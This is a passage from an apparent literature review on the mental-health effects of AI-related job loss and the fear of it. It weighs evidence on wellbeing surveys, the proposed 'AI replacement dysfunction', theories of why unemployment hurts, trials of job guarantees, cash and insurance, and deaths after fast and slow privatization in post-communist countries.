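The published version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025), is more reassuring. It reports no evidence of a sizeable negative effect on wellbeing or mental health. If anything, exposed workers' health improved, perhaps because their jobs became less physical. The results of the two versions may differ less than they seem to, since a fall of 0.04 standard deviations is not sizeable. Still, the 2023 result is too fragile to rely on heavily.

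Neither version provides much evidence about AI in 2026. The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and only about 6% of German firms used AI in 2019. Most workers in "exposed" occupations therefore had little or no contact with it, and averaging them with the few who had more could hide a serious effect. The sample also consists of middle-aged and older workers, while the fall in hiring since 2022 has mostly affected people in their early twenties.

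Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey of 6,238 employed adults from March 2026. They found that 52% used AI at work, and that rates of moderate-to-severe distress were almost identical among users (7.7%) and non-users (7.3%). People who used AI for more kinds of task were somewhat more satisfied with life, by 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra use, but 13% more likely to say they felt lonely. The link with loneliness appeared only after the researchers adjusted for income, occupation and other differences. One possible reason is that people ask a chatbot for help instead of a colleague.

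This survey questioned each person once, so it cannot show what AI caused. Among AI users, 42% lived in households earning $150,000 or more, compared with 17% of non-users. Adjusting for income helps, but it does not remove the difference between a secure, well-paid employee who chooses to use AI and an employee whose employer is testing whether AI can do the job.

*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees across the EU, found that those whose workplaces used more AI reported slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its measure of AI exposure includes software that assigns tasks and tracks workers, which many people would dislike even if their jobs were safe. The data did not support the study's hypothesis that exposed workers would feel threatened and that this feeling would explain their lower wellbeing.

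Psychologists have also asked why some workers are more vulnerable than others. A 2024 paper by Kim and Lee, cited in the trade magazine Psychiatric Times, emphasizes self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can cope or learn. If they are right, the same software could frighten one employee and interest another, and training that builds this confidence could protect mental health even if it saved no jobs.

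### Young American workers

The clearest decline in workers' mental health is among young Americans, and some people may blame AI. In *Why is the Mental Health of the Youngest American Workers in Decline?*, Blanchflower and Bryson (2026) used two large government health surveys, covering 1993 to 2025 and 1997 to 2024, and found that mental health had deteriorated fastest among young workers, especially those aged 18 to 22. It has declined less among young people who are not working, most of whom are students.

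AI cannot explain most of this decline, because it began too early. According to NBER's *The Global Decline in the Mental Health of the Young*, the share of American women under 25 who reported poor mental health on every one of the past 30 days rose from 6.1% in 2013 to 9.4% in 2023, and the share of men under 25 rose from 3.5% to 6.6%. For most of that decade few employers used AI, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022.

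A shortage of jobs is not the obvious cause either. The Hechinger Report notes that employment, working hours and relative wages have all risen since 2010 among Americans aged 16 to 24. Blanchflower and Bryson point instead to job quality. In a 2025 survey, younger workers rated their jobs worse than older workers did on six measures. The youngest workers also had the most trouble making ends meet, and probably come from poorer families than students of the same age.

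There are other possible explanations for the worsening mental health of young workers. *Further Evidence on the Global Decline in the Mental Health* (Blanchflower, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) followed individuals over time and found that their mental health worsened as they spent more time on screens. But students have phones too, so screens alone do not explain why young workers have done worse than students. *The Declining Mental Health of the Young in the UK* (Blanchflower, Bryson and Bell, 2024) found that young people's mental health in Britain was already worsening in the late 1990s, before smartphones. Bryson now thinks the British labor market may be partly responsible. In the University of Stirling's *Youth mental health crisis deepening in UK*, he observes that poor mental health among the young has risen along with youth unemployment, relative to older people.

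Blanchflower and Bryson used surveys that sample different people each year, so changes in who works at 18 could explain some of the trend. If more young people from well-off families now go to college, those left in work will be poorer on average, and their average mental health will look worse even if no individual's has changed.

AI could still be adding to the problem. If it were, mental health should have worsened faster after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others, and most among people in their early twenties, whose employment in those occupations has fallen. Nobody has published that comparison. However, the steepest decline in mental health so far is among workers aged 18 to 22, who are mostly too young to have degrees and probably have few of the office jobs that AI threatens.

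### "AI replacement dysfunction"

In September 2025, McNamara and Thornton (2025) proposed the name AIRD, in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, for an intense, persistent fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete because of AI. The term reached the general press in February 2026. Stephanie McNamara is a psychology student and Joseph Thornton a psychiatrist, both at the University of Florida. Patients might first complain of insomnia or stress, and might also feel worthless, resentful or unsure who they are without their profession. Clinicians would have to rule out other causes, such as an existing mood disorder or substance use.

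McNamara and Thornton propose AIRD for clinicians to use and test. It is not a diagnosis in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. They examined no patients and do not estimate how many people have AIRD. They rely on other research, including a 2025 study that found more anxiety and depression where workplaces had adopted AI.

McNamara and Thornton also offer a screening questionnaire with five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and suggest that a total of 10 or more may deserve a closer look. The statements cover worry about replacement, obsolete skills, avoiding news about AI, trouble imagining a meaningful future in one's career, and distress about AI at work. Only the first and last directly concern worry or distress. A translator who scores 3 for worry, 4 for obsolete skills and 3 for a bleak career outlook reaches 10, but may be sleeping well and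 calmly training to be a nurse. McNamara and Thornton acknowledge that nobody has validated the questionnaire or established the right cut-off.

The bigger question is whether AIRD differs from conditions that clinicians already recognize. Adjustment disorder, for example, covers distress in response to an identifiable source of stress, which could be a divorce, a factory closure or AI. Several kinds of data would help to settle this:

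- Interviews by clinicians who don't know the questionnaire scores, to check whether high scorers are ill.
- A comparison with people who fear losing their jobs for other reasons, such as a merger. If their symptoms are the same, the AI label adds little.
- Repeated surveys showing whether the score predicts later sick leave, treatment or depression better than standard questionnaires do.
- A representative sample, which is the only way to estimate how common the problem is.

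Other psychiatrists worry about treating a reasonable fear as an illness. In *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Andrew Brown, who specializes in the psychiatry of work, calls job loss a psychiatric emergency but advises colleagues to treat distress about it as normal, because medicalizing that distress can obscure the real problem. His advice seems right for most people. A diagnosis might help some patients be taken seriously, but it could also lead an employer to offer counseling to staff who need to know whether they will have a job next year.

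### Fear and the pace of automation

If fear of replacement harms people, forecasts that cause it can too. Landymore, in *It Turns Out That Constantly Telling Workers They're About to Be Replaced*, reports a Reuters survey in which 71% of Americans worried that AI could put too many people permanently out of work. He partly blames this worry on industry leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. But worrying about the country is different from fearing for one's own job, and no one has yet measured whether such forecasts worsen workers' mental health. Withholding forecasts would also do harm, since people who know what is coming can save, retrain or leave in time.

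Fear also complicates the case for deploying AI slowly. Attrition spares people from displacement, but it can prolong the period in which everyone wonders who will be next. Suppose a firm employs 10,000 people and will eventually need only 8,000. Suppose also that a year of fear reduces a worker's wellbeing by an eighth as much as a year of unemployment, roughly as the 2023 German estimate implies, and that displaced workers take a year to find new jobs.

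| How the firm shrinks | Cost of fear | Cost of unemployment | Total, in years of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year: 400 people leave by choice and the firm displaces 1,600 | 10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250 | 1,600 | 2,850 |
| Five years by attrition, without ruling out layoffs | 9,000 × 5 ÷ 8 = 5,625 | 0 | 5,625 |
| Five years by attrition, with a promise of no layoffs that staff believe | Close to 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |

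The table leaves out the lasting pay cuts and extra deaths that follow displacement. Counting them could easily make the one-year plan the worst of the three. Fear would probably also fade after a few years without layoffs. But the difference between the two slow plans does not depend on those details. A slow transition protects mental health much better if workers know they will not lose their jobs to it.

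Procter & Gamble may be able to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030 without displacing anyone, but employees who don't know that could spend up to four years worrying. A firm that must cut jobs can shorten the uncertainty by telling people early whose jobs will go and when. It can also move those employees to other work. Baber, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Mental Health*, cite a 2017 study of downsizing in four European countries, in which employees whose firms redeployed and supported them appeared to have no added risk of psychological illness, while those who became unemployed had more anxiety and depression.

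Rapid AI progress could also add to fear by making people doubt that new skills will last. In *The Future of AI and Job Loss* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Brown predicts "serial job loss and chronic uncertainty", as people retrain for one occupation only to see AI take over that one too. A firm's promise of job security cannot protect against this because it covers only the current job. If Brown is right, slower progress in what AI can do would reduce fear even where slower layoffs would not. His prediction is untested, and testing it would require following people who have already changed occupations because of AI.

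## Why losing work hurts, and which kinds of support help

The kind of support that helps people who lose their jobs depends on what they lose. If they mainly lose income, governments could repair most of the damage with money. But if a job also supplies something money can't buy, they would suffer even if governments replaced their full pay.

### Marienthal, Jahoda and Fryer

The argument goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna that depended on a single textile factory. The factory shut during the Great Depression, and most residents lost their jobs. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of the village, *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal"), in 1933. The villagers had more free time but did less. They borrowed about half as many books from the library, although it had stopped charging. Most became apathetic rather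 than rebellious. One woman who longed to go back to the factory said it was "not only for the money", because she hardly felt alive stuck at home.

Around 1980 Jahoda turned these observations into a theory. She argued that besides pay, its obvious benefit, work has five latent benefits that nobody designed it to have. It gives structure to the day and week, brings regular contact with people outside the family, makes people part of a shared effort that is useful to others, gives them a recognized place in society, and keeps them active. Jahoda thought that everyone needs these things and that hobbies and volunteering rarely supply enough of them.

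The psychologist David Fryer disagreed in 1986. He saw people as planners who try to shape their own lives, and thought unemployment harms them mainly by making them poor and insecure. Someone who doesn't know how they will pay next month's rent can't plan a career, a move or a family.

The two theories predict different results for policy. If Jahoda is right, a monthly payment would ease hardship but leave much of the distress, and a job program would help even if it paid no more than benefits do. If Fryer is right, enough money, paid reliably and with few conditions, would remove most of the distress, and a badly paid compulsory program might make things worse by taking away more of people's control. Both theories predict that a decent, freely chosen job will help, so distinguishing between them requires studies that separate the effects of pay from those of work.

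### What unemployed people lack

In *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, Creed and Macintyre (2001) asked 248 unemployed people what they were missing and examined which answers went with low wellbeing. Financial strain accounted for the largest share of the differences in their wellbeing. Status was the most important latent (non-financial) benefit, followed by time structure and collective purpose.

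Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, pooled 106 studies of this kind. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations. The last column gives how many standard deviations better a person's mental health tends to be for each additional standard deviation of that benefit, with the other five held constant.

| Benefit of a job | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Gap between employed and retired people | Link with mental health |
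|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | No clear gap | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Multiplying each gap by its link to mental health gives a rough idea of how much each loss matters. For unemployed people, the products add up to 0.46 standard deviations of mental health, with about a third from money and about a quarter from status. For retired people, they add up to only 0.19. Retired people have kept their income and most of their status. They have even less social contact and activity than unemployed people, but neither seems to matter much for mental health.

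These figures support both theories. Money is the strongest single factor, as Fryer would expect, but the latent benefits together account for more. Jahoda thought that modern welfare states had made poverty a minor part of the problem, and Paul and colleagues conclude that she was too optimistic.

In *The Benefits of Work*, Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from 90 sources covering 69,723 people. Money and all the latent benefits except activity accounted for the whole link between unemployment and distress. Only money, status and collective purpose helped explain the link between unemployment and life satisfaction, and they explained only part of it. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

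As in the surveys on fear of replacement, low mood may affect people's answers. The six benefits together explain only 19% of the differences in people's mental health.

### Reaching retirement age

Retirement is a better test because it can change what others expect of an unemployed person without changing much else. Someone who starts drawing a pension after years out of work still has the same empty days and about the same income.

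In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) studied 696 long-term unemployed people in the German household panel who retired between 1984 and 2009. Their average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 out of 10 in the year they retired, while their income rose by 6%. Among people who retired from a job, life satisfaction stayed at 7.2, so retirement closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. After adjustment for changes in health, income and family, unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. Among women with no earlier long spell of unemployment, the difference was 0.03 points.

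Hetschko and colleagues think the gain comes from a change in social norms. Society expects people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect it of retired people. This fits Jahoda's point about status but not the rest of her list, since retirement gave these people no new time structure, social contact or activity.

Fryer's supporters could reply that a pension is secure for life, whereas unemployment benefits can run out and often come with demands. The researchers did adjust for whether people had been looking for work, which should remove from the estimate some of the relief at no longer having to search. They couldn't separate the effect of ending stigma from the effect of ending insecurity, but the extra money was too small to explain much of the gain. Chan and colleagues cite a wider European study in which depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement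 age, again with no significant rise in government payments.

### When many people are out of work

If norms matter, unemployment should hurt less where it is common, and in some ways it does. In a 2003 study of Britain, Andrew Clark found that the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people was narrower in regions with higher unemployment. Hetschko and colleagues list similar results from Australia, South Africa and Germany. They also cite a study by Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive, who measured the strength of the work norm by how many people in a region had voted to cut unemployment benefits. The wellbeing gap was narrower where support for the cuts was weaker.

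Selection could partly explain why the wellbeing gap between unemployed and employed people narrows when unemployment rises. When unemployment is low, the people without jobs are often those with health problems or other difficulties. In a slump, many healthy people join them, which raises the average wellbeing of unemployed people even if no one suffers any less. The gap can also narrow because employed people feel worse. Chan and colleagues report that employed people's wellbeing sometimes falls when those around them lose their jobs, perhaps because they fear losing their own.

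Deaths follow the opposite pattern. In Browning and Heinesen's Danish data, displacement raised deaths over four years much more in areas of high unemployment than elsewhere. A sudden wave of layoffs might therefore reduce the shame of unemployment but make it harder to find another job and increase the risk of death. Shared unemployment also didn't prevent apathy in Marienthal, where most of the village was out of work. But the villagers were extremely poor, so their experience can't show how shared unemployment would feel to people with an adequate income.

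### Lottery winners

Lottery winners get money without losing their jobs. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in one Swedish study and $7.2 million in one American study, where the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many winners used some of the money to work less, for example by taking unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time.

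This is evidence that people value something about work besides pay, especially if work was already central to their identity. But it is weaker evidence about displaced workers, because winners who keep their jobs do so by choice and can leave at any time, and those who disliked their jobs were probably among the ones who quit. The Swedish prizes were also too small for most people to live on for decades.

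### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of pay from those of work by giving some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled Myanmar and couldn't legally take formal jobs. At the start, 78% screened positive for depression.

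The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- People in the work group earned 150 taka a day, about $1.77, for an average of three days a week. They walked around their block four times a day and recorded what their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours.
- The cash group received 450 taka a week, the same as the average worker earned, for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
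- The control group received 50 taka a week for the same survey.

The main outcome was an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, sense of control and sense of stability. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could easily be due to chance, although 450 taka a week was enough to at least double a refugee's normal consumption. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year of weekly counseling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps. At the end, 66% of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to keep working temporarily for free.

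This is strong evidence that work can improve mental health beyond the effect of its pay, at least for people who have almost nothing else to do. It gives less support to Jahoda's list. The workers did not spend their time very differently from the cash group or have many more conversations, and giving some of them a calendar of their working days made no difference. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. Men's sense of their worth to their family rose with work and, if anything, fell with cash, while women's rose with both.

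The trial is also a weak test of Fryer's theory. Two months of cash can pay for food but can't give anyone enough security to plan a future. The refugees had not recently lost careers, and the work was light, part-time and free of any risk of dismissal. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of their effect elsewhere, and their study is best read as evidence that the effect exists.

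### A job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, where in October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants had about eight weeks of training and counseling, then either took an ordinary job with a wage subsidy or joined a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and other work for the area. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation. Participants could refuse the job without losing benefits, but nobody who completed the training refused.

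Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants in pairs with similar ages, education and health. They chose one person from each pair at random to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had begun work, they surveyed both groups, and most questions received 42 or 43 answers. All outcomes in the table except income run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

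| Outcome | Early group | Waiting group | Difference, with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | +€392 (± €282) |
| Pay and latent benefits, combined | 0.68 | 0.57 | +0.11 (± 0.08) |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | +0.15 (± 0.15) |
| Freedom from anxiety | 0.81 | 0.76 | +0.05 (± 0.16) |
| Freedom from depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | +0.05 (± 0.14) |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 (± 0.10) |

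The program clearly raised income and the combined measure of pay and latent benefits, and it probably raised wellbeing. Kasy and Lehner could have missed a substantial effect on depression or anxiety because the study was small and the early group had been in work for only a few months, or there may have been no effect. A year later, both groups in Gramatneusiedl still had more income security and latent benefits than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, but the differences in depression and anxiety remained unclear. That comparison is less reliable because only about a third of the people approached in those towns answered, compared with about three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

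The status result is odd, since status had the largest gap in the pooled surveys. The waiting group may have already felt better about its status because it knew that jobs were coming. Its members rated their status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did.

Participants both worked and earned more, so this trial cannot separate Jahoda's explanation from Fryer's. It is useful for policy because it shows that a rich country can run such a program without obvious side effects. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1% of working-age people, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the program destroyed ordinary jobs.

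The US Civilian Conservation Corps, a job program that employed young men on conservation projects during the Great Depression, may have lengthened their lives. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, although their employment and wages did not improve in the short run.

### Unemployment benefits and suicide

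Unemployment benefits replace part of the wage for a limited time. In 2014 Jonathan Cylus, Maria Glymour and Mauricio Avendano compared US states from 1968 to 2008 and found that suicide rose less with unemployment where benefits were more generous, though they described the effect as small. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that generous benefits reduce the damage to unemployed people's self-reported health. O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern for suicide and job loss from robots.

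The two studies used different designs and found effects in the same direction, which makes a real effect more likely, although both have the usual limits of comparing states. Benefits may help partly by keeping people in their homes or easing the strain on their families, but these studies did not measure either.

Differences between countries are larger but harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report a study in which plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, which suggests that public support there provided some of the same protection. But attitudes to work also differ between countries. And Danish men died at much higher rates after closures despite having one of the world's most generous welfare states, so benefits on that scale don't prevent the harm.

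Most US states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, but the Pennsylvania men in Sullivan and von Wachter's study were still earning about 15% less after eleven years. Wage insurance addresses this longer loss by topping up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that a US wage insurance program for older workers displaced by trade raised their employment and earnings. No one has shown that wage insurance improves mental health, though studying it would be a natural way to test whether lower pay explains the long-run rise in deaths among displaced workers.

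### Health insurance and treatment

The best evidence on health insurance comes from Oregon, which had fewer Medicaid places than applicants in 2008 and drew names by lottery. About two years later, Katherine Baicker, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues interviewed and examined about 12,000 people who had won or lost. Having Medicaid reduced the share who screened positive for depression by about 9 percentage points, from 30%. The researchers found no clear change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

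This effect on depression is larger and better established than any that researchers have found for unemployment benefits. Treatment could explain it, but so could relief from medical bills, since Medicaid almost eliminated financially ruinous ones. The people in the lottery were poor adults, most of whom had not just lost a job. A displaced worker who had good insurance might gain more from keeping it, because a lapse could interrupt treatment. In Brazil, where everyone has public care, losing private insurance explained little of the rise in hospital admissions, so insurance probably helps more when people would otherwise have little coverage.

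Treatment helps many people with depression, and therapy can reduce the harm of losing a job. But therapy doesn't restore the job, and being out of work seems to make recovery harder. When Joshua Buckman and colleagues pooled trials of depression treatment in 2022, unemployed patients had more severe symptoms at the end than employed patients, whichever treatment they received.

### Help with finding a job

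In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a program called JOBS II on about 1,800 recently unemployed people. One group attended five half-day sessions on finding work and coping with setbacks, and the other received a booklet. Two years later, people in the first group were more likely to be working, had fewer symptoms of depression and had been less likely to have a major depressive episode. Most of the benefit went to people who had been at high risk of depression at the start.

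Few other supports have a randomized trial that shows better mental health among people who had recently lost their jobs, and this one took only 20 hours per person. But it worked in an economy where jobs were available. Kasy and Lehner cite a French trial by Bruno Crépon and colleagues in which job counseling for educated young people helped some of them find work, partly at the expense of others looking for the same jobs. Graduates now competing for fewer entry-level office jobs are in a similar position. When many people are searching, counseling may affect who gets hired more than it affects the number of people hired.

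Finding a job may not undo all the damage of losing one. In *Employment affects psychological wellbeing*, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine found that getting a job improved mental health less than losing one had harmed it. They suggest that people who have been unemployed continue to fear unemployment, as Knabe and Rätzel argued in their work on scarring.

### Cash transfers

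Cash transfers have their best record in poorer countries. Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen pooled 45 studies covering about 117,000 people and found that the transfers improved mental health and wellbeing by about 0.10 standard deviations, a small but real effect.

The results in rich countries are more disappointing. Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues evaluated an American trial that gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second. The larger payment raised people's incomes, so this trial supports cash as a way to relieve poverty much more than as a treatment for distress.

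In 2017 and 2018 Finland tested something closer to Fryer's theory. It gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, with no duty to look for work, and let them keep it if they found a job. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, and reported less depression. Removing conditions may therefore help even when the amount stays about the same. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and happier recipients may have been more likely to reply.

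None of these trials quite matches the situation of a displaced worker. Most gave extra money to people with low but steady incomes, whereas a laid-off accountant loses most of a good income. Money that keeps a family from missing mortgage payments could help their mental health more than the same sum in an ordinary month. The American null result is evidence that a modest universal payment would not replace what a job provides, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of replacing most of a lost salary.

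### How quickly support could grow

Unemployment benefits grow faster than other kinds of support because the law already entitles people to them. In March 2020, new claims in the United States rose from about 200,000 a week to more than six million within a month, and Congress added $600 to each weekly payment. Even so, many states took weeks or months to pay because their computer systems and staff could not handle the volume. In ordinary times, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive benefits. Graduates who have never held a job, the group whose prospects AI has changed most, usually don't qualify.

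In states that cover most poor adults, Medicaid can also expand without new buildings or staff. But a 2025 federal law requires many of those adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by January 2027. A worker who needs Medicaid because of a layoff could therefore lose it for not having a job. States can seek exemptions for counties with high unemployment, though a large local layoff might take time to show up in unemployment figures. Treatment is slower to expand than insurance because it takes years to train a therapist.

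Governments could open thousands of job-search courses within months, because the courses need only rooms and trained leaders. But the number of vacancies limits how much they can help, and the number of places and teachers similarly limits retraining courses.

Creating jobs is the hardest kind of support to provide quickly. In Gramatneusiedl, spending on labor programs and benefits averaged €1,092 a month per eligible person, compared with €850 in similar towns. At that rate, a program for 100,000 people would cost about €290 million a year more than ordinary support. The money looks manageable, but the program also needed trainers, supervisors and useful work suited to each person, and only 112 people were eligible over its three and a half years. A determined government can go faster. The Civilian Conservation Corps enrolled about a quarter of a million men within a few months of its creation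 in 1933, but it gave them simple outdoor work in camps, which would suit few laid-off office workers today.

Timing is another problem for job guarantees. The Gramatneusiedl program offered jobs only after nine months of unemployment, while the largest rise in deaths among Danish men came in the year of the closure. A guarantee meant to prevent those deaths would have to start within weeks, and it would then serve many people who would soon have found work on their own.

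## Fast and slow industrial declines compared

Support takes time to build, so one would expect the same number of job losses to do more psychological harm when they happen quickly. Few studies can test this. The ideal comparison would be two similar industries that lose the same number of jobs, one over two years and the other over twenty. But fast declines also tend to be larger and to happen in poorer countries, in deep recessions or under failing governments, so it is hard to tell whether speed is responsible for any rise in deaths that follows. Most of the studies also measure deaths or earnings, because hardly anyone surveyed workers' mental health while these industries were collapsing.

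### Mass privatization and deaths after communism

In Russia, premature deaths among men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. Ordinary recessions tend to lower total deaths, so this rise needs another explanation. Governments across the former communist countries were privatizing state industry, some within a couple of years and others much more slowly, which let researchers study whether speed mattered.

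*Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. The researchers defined mass privatization as transferring at least 25% of large state firms within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. Men's death rates rose by 12.8% in countries that did this (margin of error 7.9% to 17.7%). Male unemployment rose by 56%, which the researchers proposed as one reason for the increase in deaths.

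LSHTM's *Countries undergoing economic change urged to limit social and health costs* (2009) compares two groups of countries. In the five with the largest rises in male mortality (Russia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia), deaths rose by 42% and unemployment roughly tripled. In the five that did best (Albania, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovenia), deaths fell by 10%. LSHTM credits the second group's more gradual approach, but the Czech Republic fits that explanation poorly because it gave away much of its industry through vouchers within a few years.

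The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the result. In a letter to The Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they note that Stuckler and colleagues found the link only in the former Soviet Union and not in central and eastern Europe. They therefore reanalyzed the former Soviet countries with three changes:

- They recoded the measure of mass privatization to match its published definition, because the original coding did not.
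- They allowed one or two years for the policy to affect deaths.
- They adjusted for each country's long-term trend in death rates.

Any one of these changes substantially weakened the link, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and the adjustment for trends, privatization appeared to lower mortality. *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, a longer paper by Earle and Gehlbach (2010), also found no evidence that privatization raised deaths across Russia's regions, and little support for the idea that it affected mortality through unemployment.

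*Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski, 2010) also rejected the claim, citing problems in the data and implausible assumptions about timing. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Gerry's team pointed out that Russia announced its mass privatisation program in December 1992 and completed it in June 1994, so the program could not have affected deaths in 1992 and could have affected those in 1993 only weakly.

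Stuckler told RFE/RL that his critics had changed the model so much that they were no longer testing his hypothesis. He has a point about the trends. If privatization pushed deaths up steadily for several years, adjusting for each country's own trend would remove part of a real effect. But a result that disappears after two reasonable changes is too fragile to support advice to governments. *The journals are full of great studies* (2012) rejected the result again and the original team replied that year, but the exchange didn't produce a more robust cross-country estimate.

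Unemployment is also a poor explanation for the rise in deaths in Russia. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that Russian industrial output fell by 35% between 1990 and 1993, while industrial employment fell by only 9%. Firms kept their workers but cut or delayed their pay. Deaths peaked in 1994, but most of Russia's industrial job losses in the 1990s came after 1993.

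### Fast and slow privatization in Russian towns

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 towns in European Russia that each depended on one big employer. In ten of them, at least 90% of the employer's shares passed to private owners within two years. In the other ten, less than 50% did in any two-year period. The researchers matched the two groups on features such as population, wages, medical care and earlier death rates. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers visited randomly chosen homes and asked residents about their parents, siblings and partners, including whether and when they had died.

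Of the men aged 20 to 69 in the fast-privatized towns, 10.6% died between 1992 and 1998, compared with 9.3% in the slow ones, or about 14 extra deaths per 1,000 men. After adjustment for age, education and occupation, the death rate was 17% higher in the fast towns. Adjusting for drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty as well reduced the difference to 13%, with a margin of error from 1% to 26%. The 13% figure may be too low, because some men may have drunk more because of what happened to the factory. Women's deaths rose by a similar proportion, but too few women died for the estimate to be clear.

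Two checks support the finding. Death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatization, and they did not differ among relatives who had spent most of the 1990s living elsewhere.

Vlassov and Vishnevsky's comment *Privatisation and mortality in Russia* (2017) offers other explanations. Many demographers think the anti-alcohol campaign of the late 1980s had postponed some of the deaths that occurred in the early 1990s. That could explain a national spike, but not why fast towns did worse than slow ones. The comment's more damaging suggestion is that the government at first banned some enterprises from privatizing, and that the towns around them kept privileged supplies of goods for longer. If so, those supplies may have made the slow towns healthier. The check on earlier death rates can't rule this out, because the difference in supplies would have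 appeared only after 1991.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because it includes 12,086 men but the speed of privatization varied only between 20 towns. When Azarova and colleagues used a model that allows for differences between towns, the margin of error around the 17% estimate widened to between 1% and 36%. *Mass Privatization and Mortality in Small and Medium Sized Industrial Towns* (Irdam, Azarova and colleagues, 2017) used the same survey project and estimated a gap of about 15%, with a margin of error that reaches zero. It found no clear difference between the slow Russian towns and towns in Belarus, which avoided mass privatization.

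A modest rise in men's deaths in the fast-privatized towns is plausible but not certain. Even if real, it is weak evidence about the speed of job loss. The fast towns may have privatized more in total as well as sooner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. Relatives also reported that 13% of men in each group had been out of work in the 1990s, so the difference in deaths probably came from something other than unemployment. One possible cause is unpaid wages. Another is the loss of the housing, clinics and day care that big Soviet employers had provided, which local governments took over without enough money to run them properly.

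### Hungary lost industrial jobs faster than Russia

Scheiring and colleagues studied job losses directly in Hungary, with the same kind of survey of relatives, covering 42,800 people in 52 towns. Between 1989 and 1995, men in the 16 towns that lost at least half their industrial jobs had 21% higher odds of dying than men in the other 36 towns. The researchers found no clear effect for women. All the towns lost jobs over the same few years, so those that lost more also lost them faster, and the study cannot separate the effect of the size of the losses from the effect of their speed.

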